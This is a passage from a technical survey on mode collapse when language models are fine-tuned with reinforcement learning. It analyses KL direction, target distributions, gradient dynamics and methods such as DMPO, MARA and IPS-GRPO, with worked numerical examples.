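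Chan and colleagues used the same normalised weights for their forward-KL updates with continuous actions. Kobayashi's forward-KL update multiplies ∇log π(a) by exp((Q − V)/β) − 1, where V is the learned average value of the state, and doesn't divide by π(a). The weight is 6.4 for an action 2β above the average and −0.86 for one 2β below it. Kobayashi calls this optimism, since good surprises count for more than bad ones. But two equally good actions get the same weight however rare one of them is, so unlike UREX, the update doesn't favour neglected actions.

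### Matching the target within a group

For long answers, dividing by the policy's probability produces extreme weights. If two 400-token answers have average log-probabilities of −0.20 and −0.25 per token, the first is e²⁰, or almost 500 million, times as probable as the second. If their rewards were equal, UREX would give practically all the weight to the second. Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), introduced by Li and colleagues, avoids this by defining both the target and the policy over a small group of answers.

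DMPO uses the group of answers that GRPO already samples from the policy. It gives each answer a target share proportional to exp(R/β), normalised over the group. With β = 1, rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 produce shares of 0.34, 0.34, 0.20 and 0.12. For the policy's shares, DMPO takes each answer's average log-probability per token, exponentiates it and normalises over the group. It then adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss, with a weight λ. This adds little computation because it requires no new samples and no estimate of the full Z.

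Squared error is a looser approximation to forward KL than it looks. Li and colleagues chose it because the forward-KL gradient contains the target share divided by the policy share, which can grow without limit. But the policy share is a softmax, and its derivative contains a factor that cancels this division. The gradient with respect to each answer's average log-probability is therefore the policy share minus the target share, which never exceeds 1 in magnitude. With squared error, that factor remains, so the gradient for an answer shrinks to zero as its policy share does. Li and colleagues criticise reverse KL for the same weakness.

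Averaging over tokens keeps the policy shares from becoming that small, but it also means they are no longer proportional to the policy's actual probabilities. Li and colleagues state that a perfect match would make the policy sample answers in proportion to exp(R/β), but only the shares would have those proportions. For example, if two 400-token answers have rewards that differ by 0.1, again with β = 1, their target shares differ by a factor of 1.1. If the policy shares match those targets, the policy's actual probabilities for the two answers differ by a factor of e⁴⁰.

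DMPO also changes the target distribution, not just the direction of the divergence. It works best with β between 0.8 and 1.2, and rewards in its main experiments never exceed 1.1. At β = 1, the best answer in a group therefore gets at most three times the target share of the worst, a much flatter target than the one Li and colleagues attribute to GRPO. Any gain over GRPO could come from this flatter target. When Li and colleagues trained the model on the matching term alone, without the GRPO loss, its solutions were of almost the same quality as GRPO's.

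TMPO applies the group idea to image generators that turn noise into a picture over many steps. It samples 27 trajectories per prompt, which share their early steps to save computation, and scores each by the logarithm of its target share minus the logarithm of its policy share. Averaging these scores with the target shares as weights gives exactly the forward KL within the group. But the training update samples trajectories from the policy and weights them equally. Each score equals R/β − log π plus a term common to the whole group, so apart from that term and the clipping, the update follows the reverse-KL gradient with an entropy bonus.

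This affects how to read TMPO's toy experiment, in which a small model had to match a reward with several separate clusters. GRPO collapsed onto one cluster even with a KL penalty, while TMPO covered them all. The result is evidence that rewarding rare answers helps, but we can infer little from it about the effect of the divergence's direction.

### Rehearsing answers from the starting policy

*The Choice of Divergence* samples from the starting policy, which is easy to sample, instead of from the reward's target. Its method, DPH-RL, has two stages. Before training, the starting policy answers each prompt eight times. A prompt goes into a "near-perfect" set if at least six of those answers are correct (seven for a stronger model) and one further answer is also correct. The rest go into an exploration set. In the experiments on writing SQL queries, the near-perfect set contained 2,248 of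 8,958 prompts.

During training, the exploration prompts use PPO's clipped loss with no KL penalty, so the model is free to move away from its initial policy. On the near-perfect prompts, the forward-KL version drops the reward and rehearses old successes by raising the log-probability of the stored correct answers, all weighted equally. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from the two policies to their midpoint. Both versions can use stored answers and their probabilities, so the reference model doesn't have to run during training. The main overhead is sampling those answers beforehand.

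On prompts the starting policy already answers almost perfectly, DPH-RL changes the target of the KL penalty as well as its direction. It trains on stored answers that the starting policy generated and the checker accepted. These are samples from the filtered reference, so raising their log-probability fits the policy to that distribution by forward KL. On harder prompts, DPH-RL still follows the ordinary policy gradient, and its only protection against collapse is whatever carries over from the easier prompts.

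To test diversity directly, the researchers built a model that wrote SQL in five distinct styles, trained it further and sampled 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in a single style, whereas forward KL preserved several. This shows that rehearsal can preserve styles, but not that the reverse-KL penalty removed them, since the paper also finds that models trained with no penalty lose diversity.

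### Moving between the two directions

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the target fixed and vary the divergence, which makes their method the closest match to the theory. They use α-divergences, a family that approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. (*The Choice of Divergence* also tests this family but numbers it the other way round.) The target is always the filtered reference, and each update works as follows:

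1. Sample answers from the current policy and check them.
2. Estimate the reference's success rate on the prompt from the same answers, using importance weights. This rate is the normalising constant of the filtered reference.
3. Divide each correct answer's probability under the reference by that rate to get its target probability p. For wrong answers, p is zero.
4. Score each answer as (p/π)^(1−α) − 1, with a maximum of 10.
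5. Subtract the average score of the other answers to the prompt, then take a policy-gradient step.

Suppose the filtered reference gives two correct answers a probability of 0.5 each. The policy writes the first with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.05, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The scores before step 5 depend on α like this:

| Answer | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
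| Common correct answer | −0.44 | −0.25 | −0.001 |
| Rare correct answer | 9 | 2.16 | 0.002 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0, the rare correct answer gets a large positive score, and the common one gets a negative score because it is more probable than the target requires. Near α = 1, the two correct answers score almost the same, as in REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0, where only correctness matters. The scores omit a factor of 1/(1−α). With that factor, the penalty for a wrong answer would grow without limit as α approaches 1, which corresponds to the infinite reverse KL to the filtered reference.

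The ratio p/π is also much more stable than the weights in UREX. When training begins, the policy is the reference, so every correct answer has the same ratio, one divided by the success rate. The method needs no samples beyond those of ordinary training, but it needs the reference's probability for each answer. Noise is again the main difficulty, and Kruszewski and colleagues report that training is unstable at α of 0.5 or below without the cap on scores. At α = 0, the cap gives a correct answer 11 times too rare the same push as one a million times too rare, so it limits forward KL's advantage where it should be greatest.

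In Kruszewski and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in the formal language Lean, lowering α generally reduced single-attempt accuracy somewhat but improved the chance of success over many attempts. This is the most direct support for the view, since α changed while the target did not, but it comes from one model on one kind of task. They also point out that the divergence could affect which policy fits best within a restricted family, or the path that training takes. They suggest starting with a low α and raising it during training. If the final model were more diverse than one trained at the high α throughout, that would suggest that the path matters.

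## The view that the target is already concentrated

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target is often narrow to begin with, whereas the reverse-KL explanation of collapse predicts a trained policy narrower than its target. They consider the policy that would result if training solved the problem perfectly, with unlimited compute and a policy that could take any form. Under common settings, that policy would put nearly all its probability on a single region of good answers. Successful training would then produce collapse, and a better fit to the same target would not prevent it. The final version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), draws this conclusion for any training algorithm and for a KL penalty in either direction.

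### The odds between two answers

With the usual KL penalty, the target is T(a) = ref(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Z. Since Z is the same for all answers, it cancels when we divide one answer's probability by another's:

T(a) / T(b) = [ref(a) / ref(b)] · exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β ).

Taking logarithms gives

log [T(a) / T(b)] = log [ref(a) / ref(b)] + (R(a) − R(b)) / β.

The log-odds between two answers under the target are their log-odds under the reference plus their reward difference divided by β. So we need only the rewards and reference probabilities of two good answers, and β, to tell whether the target covers both.

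If the reference gives both answers the same probability, only the reward difference matters. With a difference of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, the log-odds are 100, so the better answer is e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as probable as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues say that at this β the target in effect contains a single solution. The odds stay within 2 to 1 only if the two rewards agree to within 0.0007. A learned reward model will rarely score two good answers that closely, and some of the difference between them may be noise. A checker's rewards have the same problem if they include a small extra term, such as a length penalty. If the penalty lowers one correct answer's reward by 0.01 relative to the other's, that answer becomes 22,000 times less probable than the other.

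GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used β, but the original GRPO run used 0.04. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 gives odds of only 12 to 1. However, GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies differences when the rewards in a group are close together. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a difference of 0.1 becomes a difference of 1, and the odds are roughly e²⁵ to 1 even at a β of 0.04.

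Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus removes the reference from the formula but leaves the reward term unchanged. Raising β spreads probability more evenly over the good answers, but it also leaves more on the poor ones. GX-Chen and colleagues found both effects in a simulation with 100 possible answers, where a high β improved coverage of the good answers but did not make it perfect.

When two answers have equal rewards, as correct answers do under a simple checker, the reward term is zero at every β, so the target keeps the reference's odds between them. In another simulation, the reference made one correct answer 15 times as probable as another, and a policy that started out uniform ended training with the same ratio. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones, but never from a common correct answer to a rare one. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that poor exploration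 does not cause this. The rare answer would still be rare in the target even if the policy sampled it constantly.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which answer the target prefers. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while a better but less familiar one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The reference favours the familiar answer by 1.90 in log-odds, and the reward favours the better one by 0.25/β. These are equal when

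β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (−4.05 + 5.95) = 0.25 / 1.90 ≈ 0.13.

The odds on either side of this value are as follows:

| β | More probable answer under the target | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar | 5.2 to 1 |
| 0.15 | Familiar | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.10 | Better | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.04 | Better | 77 to 1 |
| 0.01 | Better | about 10 billion to 1 |

In the corresponding simulation, the trained policy's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The target is balanced only over a narrow range of β, from about 0.10 to 0.21, where the odds are within 2 to 1. With three or more good answers, there may be no such range. A single β makes them all equally probable only if each answer's reward happens to equal a constant minus β times its reference log-probability.

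### Adjusting the rewards to flatten the target

GX-Chen and colleagues' repair, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets the rewards of good answers so that they meet this condition. It adds a few steps to each round of training:

1. Sample a batch of answers and score them as usual.
2. Choose a threshold τ above which an answer counts as good. This can be a constant if the range of rewards is known, or an upper percentile of the batch if not.
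3. Among the good answers, pick the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
4. Leave the rewards of answers below τ unchanged, and give every good answer the adjusted reward R(z) + β [log ref(z) − log ref(a)].
5. Update the policy with these rewards and the ordinary KL penalty.

A good answer gets a larger bonus when it is less probable under the reference. Substituting the adjusted reward into the target's formula cancels ref(a), so every good answer gets the same weight, ref(z) exp(R(z)/β).

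The earlier example, where the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, shows the effect. A and C are good answers with a reward of 1, B is bad with a reward of 0, and β is about 0.31. A is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1, while C's reward rises to 1 + 0.31 × log 6, or about 1.56. The weights before normalising are then 0.6 × 24.5 = 14.7 for A, 0.3 for B, and 0.1 × 147 = 14.7 for C. The target changes from (0.84, 0.02, 0.14) to (0.495, 0.01, 0.495).

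The bonus shrinks with β. At β = 0.001, C's reward would be only 1.0018, but this still equalises the target because the formula divides reward differences by β.

MARA can also lower a reward. For the pair with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, with a β of 0.10 and a threshold τ of 0.75, the familiar answer is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.75, while the better answer's reward falls from 1.0 to 0.94. The target already favoured the better answer at this β, and MARA removes that preference. Good and very good answers above the threshold now have equal probability under the target, so the choice of τ matters when rewards vary.

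We can also see MARA as an entropy bonus restricted to good answers. With the policy's KL penalty included, a good answer's total score is R(z) + β log ref(z) − β log π(a). The first two terms are the same for all good answers in the batch, so their scores differ only by how probable each answer is under the current policy. Bad answers don't get this bonus and still incur the full penalty for departing from the reference.

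Equal probability for every good answer may not be what a developer wants. The formula equalises individual answers, so a strategy that can be worded in 1,000 ways gets 100 times the probability of one that can be worded in ten. Among answers above the threshold, it also removes the extra probability that the reference gives to fluent text. A checker that checks only the final result will accept pages of nonsense followed by a correct result, and there are vastly more such answers than sensible ones. A policy that matched MARA's target exactly would therefore produce mostly nonsense. Short training runs are unlikely to reach that point, because a policy that starts as a copy of the reference almost never samples these answers, but the target does nothing to prevent it in longer runs.

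### Binary rewards and the filtered reference

Dymetman examines the equal-reward case in more detail. Without a penalty, all policies that give only correct answers tie for the best score. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the gradient signal does not depend on how such a policy spreads probability among those answers.

A KL penalty breaks this tie. Let s be the reference's success rate on a prompt. For a policy π that gives only correct answers, the penalty splits into two parts:

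KL(π‖ref) = KL(π‖filtered reference) + log(1/s).

The second part is the same for all such policies, so the one with the smallest penalty is the filtered reference itself. The target approaches it as β shrinks. Under the target, a correct answer has probability

T(a) = ref(a) exp(1/β) / [ s exp(1/β) + 1 − s ],

which tends to ref(a)/s, while the total probability of the wrong answers tends to zero. Dymetman calculates that a reference with a success rate of 10% needs a β of about 0.23 for a target that is correct 90% of the time. At a β of 0.04, the target gives wrong answers a total probability of only about one in eight billion. Lowering β further hardly changes the target.

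The value of β does affect how much the objective rewards a policy for matching the filtered reference. Dymetman's example has five answers with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which the first three are correct. The filtered reference is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), and its penalty is log 2, or 0.69. A policy that always gives the first answer has a penalty of log 10, or 2.30. Both have a perfect expected reward, so the filtered reference scores 1.61β higher on the objective, which is 0.064 at a β of 0.04 and only 0.0016 at a β of 0.001. This advantage remains for any positive β, but when β is small, a tiny difference in accuracy can outweigh it.

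Dymetman shows this by comparing two imperfect policies. One is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers exactly as the filtered reference does. The other, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer 88% of the time. Their penalties, before multiplying by β, are 0.44 and 1.22. The narrow policy's expected reward is 0.05 higher and its weighted penalty is 0.78β larger, so it scores higher overall whenever β is below about 0.064. An unrestricted optimiser would reach the target, which scores higher than both. But if training can only reach policies like these two, a small β favours the narrow one, even though the target at that β is almost exactly the filtered reference.

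One might try to avoid the problem by replacing the target with its limit. But the reverse KL to the filtered reference is infinite for any policy that can still make a mistake, so it cannot rank one such policy above another. The convergence itself works in only one direction. The forward divergence from the filtered reference to the target is

log[ 1 + ((1 − s)/s) exp(−1/β) ],

which goes to zero with β. The reverse divergence, from the target to the filtered reference, is infinite for every positive β.

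Kruszewski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the gradient. The gradient of reverse KL contains the gradient of expected reward multiplied by 1/β, so at a β of 0.001 the push towards correctness has 1,000 times the weight of the pull towards the reference. This explains why the penalty offers little resistance to collapse at small β, but not why the policy would concentrate in the first place, since any mixture of correct answers does equally well on correctness alone.

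### Policies narrower than their target

How much the target explains depends on what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues informally call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard, a target that makes one correct answer 15 times as probable as another is narrow, even if the starting model had the same odds. But critics of reasoning models usually complain that training has removed diversity the starting model had.

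*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to separate the two. It measures concentration by the probability that two independent samples are the same answer, and splits the excess over a desired distribution into a part due to the objective and a part due to estimation, approximation and optimisation. If we want A and C to be equally probable in the three-answer example, two samples should match with probability 0.5. The probability is 0.73 under the unadjusted target of (0.84, 0.02, 0.14) and 1 under a policy that always gives A. The objective therefore accounts for 0.23 of that policy's excess, and estimation, approximation and optimisation account for the other 0.27.

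With equal rewards, the target multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a prompt by the same factor, which is never less than 1. Under the target, every correct answer is therefore at least as likely to appear in a given number of samples as it was under the starting model, so pass@k cannot be lower at any k. Dymetman notes that pass@k sometimes does fall in practice, which could not happen if the trained policy fit the target perfectly.

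Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call this prediction the filter baseline. It holds at every β, and at every step of a training method that multiplies each answer's probability by a factor depending only on its reward. They warn that the baseline applies within each prompt, so a statistic that pools accepted answers across prompts can shift even if training only filters, because accuracy rises more on some prompts than on others.

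In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model on mathematics problems with six variants of reinforcement learning. They grouped the correct, validly reasoned answers to each problem by solution strategy, and calculated an effective number of strategies from the entropy of these groups. This number fell for all twelve trained models, to between 83.7% and 99.9% of its starting value, whereas the filter baseline predicts no change. With GRPO, it fell to 94.2% for the smaller model and 89.6% for the larger. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest reductions could be noise, but noise is unlikely to have pushed all twelve in the same direction.

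The loss is much larger on a task whose solutions can all be listed. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used the Countdown game, in which a player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. They listed every valid solution with a solver, sampled 320 answers to each problem, and counted how many of the listed solutions appeared. Between an early and a late checkpoint of a PPO run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while coverage of the solutions fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. In a GRPO run, accuracy rose from 12.1% to 42.9% and coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8%. If training had multiplied the probabilities of all the correct answers to each problem by the same factor, coverage would have risen along with accuracy.

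The PPO run's starting model rarely wrote an answer in a valid format, so Zhou and Li compared checkpoints with each other. Their figures therefore do not measure the loss from the reference itself. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and cut off the least probable tokens, which makes any concentration look greater, although they report the same trade-off under other sampling settings.

The target also can't fully explain the results of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment with a language model. They asked a model to choose 1 or 2 at random and gave each answer a reward of 1. In all but one of the ordinary runs, which covered a range of β, the model ended up giving only one answer. In most runs this was 1, which the starting model preferred. These runs could be close to their target if that preference was strong enough. But the target doesn't make 2 more probable than 1 at any β,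 so it can't explain the runs that ended on 2.

Many runs with MARA kept both answers, which shows that changing the target can prevent collapse. This result is weaker evidence that the original target caused the collapse. MARA's score for a good answer rises as the policy gives that answer less probability, so the method would also counteract a collapse caused by the way updates move the policy.

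*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* and GX-Chen and colleagues take opposite views of the penalty's role. The former holds that maximising expected return pushes the policy to collapse, and that the penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning. When rewards are equal, the evidence fits this view better than the view that the target is already narrow, because the target with the penalty is as diverse as the reference allows.

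Li, Pandey and Chen tested the filter baseline with a small transformer that multiplied single digits, for which they could compute every answer's probability exactly. They calculated each gradient in full, without sampling, and used no penalty. For each of 64 prompts, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. The baseline predicts that the wrong answer's share of the accepted probability, averaged over prompts, will stay at its starting value of about 13%. When each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5%. When all the prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the share barely changed on average at one learning rate, but rose by 60 percentage points at a rate three times as high. The formula for the target includes neither the learning rate nor the number of other prompts that accept an answer.

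Dymetman reports a collapse that a restricted policy family cannot explain either. The answers were sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The policy could represent the filtered reference exactly, and training followed the exact gradient of the penalised objective. When training started from the reference, the policy still collapsed at small β, because the early push towards correctness led it to a concentrated solution before it could get near the target. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, although the target was the same.

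## The view that the updates themselves concentrate the policy

The remaining explanation for the collapse of Dymetman's three-token policy is the path that training takes, since neither a restricted policy family nor a narrow target explains it. Expected reward is the same however the policy divides a given amount of probability among equally good answers, so the update rule determines the division. Ordinary gradient steps raise the probability of common answers faster than that of rare ones. Sampling noise can also concentrate a policy, even when all the good answers start out equally probable.

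### Ordinary gradient steps favour common actions

Take a softmax policy, and write p_i for the probability of action i, r_i for its reward and z_i for its logit, the adjustable number that the softmax turns into a probability. Raising z_i raises log p_i at a rate of 1 − p_i and lowers the log-probability of every other action at a rate of p_i. The slope of the expected reward is therefore

∂/∂z_i Σ p_k r_k = p_i r_i − p_i Σ p_k r_k = p_i (r_i − average reward).

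With very small steps, each logit moves at this speed.

Now take three actions with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. The average reward is p1 + p2, so both good actions beat it by p3, the probability of the wrong action. Their logits move at speeds of p1·p3 and p2·p3. Dividing one speed by the other removes p3:

dz1/dz2 = p1/p2 = exp(z1 − z2).

Rearranging gives exp(−z1) dz1 = exp(−z2) dz2, so exp(−z1) − exp(−z2) stays constant throughout training. If we set the logits to the logarithms of the starting probabilities, the two terms start at 3.33 and 5, and the difference stays at −1.67. The odds between the good actions are then

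p1/p2 = 1 + 1.67·exp(z1).

Training raises z1 without limit, so the odds also grow without limit. The other logit has a ceiling, because exp(−z2) can never fall below 1.67. The three logits also keep a constant sum, which is enough to work out the whole path:

| p1 | p2 | Wrong action | Odds p1/p2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.200 | 50% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.563 | 0.281 | 16% | 2 | 5.6 |
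| 0.722 | 0.241 | 3.8% | 3 | 20 |
| 0.852 | 0.142 | 0.6% | 6 | 110 |
| 0.947 | 0.053 | 0.05% | 18 | 1,130 |

Training time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

The second action gains probability at first, because both good actions take probability from the wrong one. It drops below its starting probability of 0.20 only when the wrong action is down to about 1.7%. From then on, the wrong action has little probability left to lose, and the first action grows by taking probability from the second, even though the gradient keeps raising the second action's logit.

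Multiplying all the speeds by the same factor, for example by changing the learning rate or dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, changes only the last column of the table. The odds depend on where accuracy started and how far it has risen. If the good actions had begun at 3% and 2%, with the same odds of 1.5, the odds would have reached about 22 by the time the wrong action had fallen to 0.6%. In this model, concentration is worst on problems that the policy rarely solved at first and almost always solves by the end.

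### The natural gradient leaves the odds alone

The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the logits move. The natural gradient measures it by how much the policy's probabilities change, in terms of KL divergence. For a softmax policy, this correction cancels the factor p_i, and each logit moves at a speed of

r_i − average reward.

Two actions with the same reward now move at the same speed, so the odds in the example stay at 1.5 while the wrong action disappears. The policy ends at (0.6, 0.4, 0), which is the starting policy restricted to correct actions. During training, its probabilities are proportional to the starting probabilities times exp(r_i × time). The target under a KL penalty has the same formula, with β equal to 1/time.

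*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* proves a similar result for steps of any size. If the new policy maximises expected reward minus a penalty on the forward KL from the old policy to the new one, it multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor. With a penalty weight of 1, the best step from (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) is to (0.42, 0.28, 0.29), which keeps the odds between the first two answers at 1.5.

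The objective alone does not make the odds drift, because natural gradient ascent on the same expected reward preserves them. TRPO approximates the natural gradient, while PPO and GRPO normally take ordinary gradient steps. A language model is more complicated than either calculation because it has no separate logit for each answer, so a step that raises the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of many others.

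### Is collapse inevitable under expected return?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes the strongest version of the argument. Its theorem concerns outcomes, such as a final answer or a finished molecule, which a policy may be able to reach in many ways. For a softmax policy over outcomes that follows the exact gradient, the theorem gives

rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j,

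where a_i is the advantage, the outcome's reward minus the average reward. This is the difference between the two logit speeds derived above. The paper concludes that the ratio between outcomes grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularisation or optimisation algorithm.

The theorem is correct, but exponential growth does not follow from it. The ratio would grow exponentially if its logarithm rose at a steady rate. The paper argues that this rate increases because the leading outcome's probability keeps rising, but that rise also moves the average reward towards the leading outcome's own reward, so that outcome's advantage shrinks to zero. In the three-action example, the log-odds rise at a rate of 0.05 at the start and only 0.0004 by the last row of the table. The odds grow fourfold in the first 110 units of time but reach only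 18 by time 1,130. Fourfold growth every 110 units would have taken them past two million by then.

Late in training, the wrong action's probability is about one divided by twice the training time, and the odds of the first good action over the second grow with the square root of time. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, speeds this up. With very large groups, the odds then grow roughly in proportion to time, still far slower than exponentially. The first action's probability does eventually approach 1, but if training stops at 96% accuracy, the odds have only risen from 1.5 to 3.

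The natural gradient is a counterexample to the claim about optimisation algorithms. The paper's abstract describes the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities as changing linearly with the difference in their rewards. This is how the log-ratio behaves under the natural gradient, so it never changes when the rewards are equal.

The paper says that its result still holds with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty as long as the objective remains expected return, but adding a penalty changes the objective. The proof differentiates expected return alone, without either term. With a KL penalty, the reward in the gradient becomes r_i − β log(p_i/ref_i), and the subtracted term grows as action i becomes more probable relative to the reference policy.

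When the starting policy is the reference, the penalty's effect depends heavily on β. For the policy in the table with odds of 6, the reward raises the log-odds at a rate of 0.0040, while a penalty with a β of 0.04 lowers them at 0.0144, so the odds would fall. Unless some action already has zero probability, the penalised gradient vanishes only at the target, where the odds are 1.5. At a β of 0.001, even for the policy with odds of 18, the reward raises the log-odds at 0.00043, faster than the penalty lowers them at 0.00025. A weak penalty therefore lets the policy concentrate a long way before reversing the trend, which is consistent with Dymetman's finding that training from the reference collapsed at small β.

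*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a small transformer that finds paths through a graph. In the main test, the model had to write out a route from one node to another in a random graph of 100 nodes. The paper's analysis of the KL penalty shows that, where training settles, each next node's probability is either zero or given by the usual formula for the target, with the chance that the path is valid as the reward.

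Without a penalty, the trained model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, but the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until only one remained for each problem. With a penalty, the model kept many paths and made more mistakes. Stronger penalties increased both effects.

### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

The remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* is inverse probability scaling, which replaces an outcome's reward r_i with r_i/p_i and treats p_i as a fixed number when taking the gradient. A rare outcome then gets a larger reward, which makes up for how seldom the policy samples it. The logits move at speeds of

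r_i − p_i·R, where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes.

In the three-action example R is 2, so the speeds at the start are 0.4 for the first good action, 0.6 for the second and −1 for the wrong one. The rarer good action now gains probability faster. The policy stops changing when every p_i equals r_i/R, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the paper proves that the policy converges to this point from any start.

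These speeds are R times (r_i/R − p_i), and for a softmax policy the gradient of forward KL with respect to each logit is the policy's probability minus the target's. Inverse probability scaling is therefore gradient descent on forward KL to a target proportional to reward. The scaling changes the target and the direction of the divergence as well as the learning signal, although the paper presents it as a correction to the signal.

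A target proportional to reward has its own drawbacks. If ten outcomes have a reward of 1 and a thousand have a reward of 0.1, the thousand poor ones together get 91% of the probability. Adding a constant to every reward leaves an ordinary policy gradient unchanged on average but changes this target. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, adding 1 to each would move the target from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

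The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates each outcome's probability by its share of the sampled group. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains one correct outcome 12 times and another 4 times. Ordinary GRPO gives all 16 the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. IPS-GRPO divides the rewards by 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 1.33 and 4. The group mean is 2, so answers with the common outcome get a negative advantage and answers with the rare one get a positive advantage. The method needs outcomes that repeat within a group. If all 16 were different, every reward would be multiplied by 16 and GRPO's normalisation would cancel the change. Estimates from small groups are also noisy, so the method sets a minimum on the estimated share.

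The paper first tests this on a hyper-grid, a grid with two or four dimensions. The policy starts in one corner, and at each step it either increases one coordinate by 1 or stops and collects the reward for its position. Every position earns at least 0.1, and separate, symmetrically arranged regions earn much more, with four such regions in two dimensions and 16 in four. The paper compares IPS-GRPO with GRPO and FlowRL, a method meant to match a distribution defined by the reward. All three have an entropy bonus.

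In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL put most of their probability on one of the four regions, while IPS-GRPO covered all four. IPS-GRPO's distance from the reward-proportional distribution was about a ninth of theirs. In four dimensions, its distance was only 29% smaller. This measure favours IPS-GRPO because GRPO is not designed to match that distribution. However, GRPO's objective gives no advantage to choosing one of four equally good regions over covering them all.

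In a second grid test, two outcomes had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO reached both early in training but ended with nearly all its samples at the first. If every path were equally likely, the first outcome would be only five times as common as the second, so the number of paths alone does not explain the result. IPS-GRPO reached the two outcomes about equally often, but it still settled on a few of the paths to each.

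### Collapse from an equal start

If two good actions have the same probability, exact gradient steps move their logits at the same speed, so the odds between them stay at 1. The paper with the theorem calls such ties unstable, and in practice sampling breaks them almost immediately. For example, when nine correct answers are drawn from three equally likely ones, each appears exactly three times only 8.5% of the time.

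*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* tests whether this is enough to cause collapse. Its policy is a softmax over 20 tokens, of which three are correct, so the researchers could read off every probability at every step. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, with no KL penalty, from three starting points and with five random seeds for each:

| Starting shares of the three correct tokens | Winner in the five runs |
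|---|---|
| 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | The first token every time |
| 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | The first token every time |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | First token three times, the others once each |

All 15 runs collapsed towards a single correct token, while the total probability of the correct tokens stayed high. Runs that started with equal probabilities collapsed more slowly. Since the policy could represent any distribution over the 20 tokens and the reward treated the three correct ones alike, neither a restricted policy family nor a preference in the objective can explain which correct token each run collapsed towards.

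The paper attributes the concentration to noise combined with the drift derived above. It calculates that the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers in one update is proportional to the difference between their probabilities. If they start out equally probable, the expected change is zero, and one moves ahead by chance. After that, the more probable answer tends to increase its lead. An answer that becomes too rare to appear in most groups seldom gets any push.

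The researchers compare this process to a Pólya urn, in which one draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. The analogy explains why the winner is arbitrary, but it understates the collapse. In a standard urn, each colour's expected share stays constant, and the shares settle at random values without any colour taking over. Under GRPO's updates, the leader's expected share rises.

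In the same 20-token setting, the researchers also tried two remedies. Their own method penalises the forward KL from a uniform distribution over correct answers to the policy's distribution over them. It kept the probabilities of the three correct tokens nearly equal and left very little probability on the wrong ones. An ordinary entropy bonus also kept the correct tokens balanced, but it moved probability onto wrong tokens, and larger bonuses moved more.

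### Noise that averages to zero

The 20-token experiment does not show how much of the collapse comes from noise, because the drift dominates as soon as one token leads. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective* isolates the noise with a procedure called iterative self-distillation. The model samples answers, trains on all of them as if each had earned a reward of 1, with no baseline, and repeats. Since E_π[∇log π] is zero, the average update is zero, and the parameters move at random.

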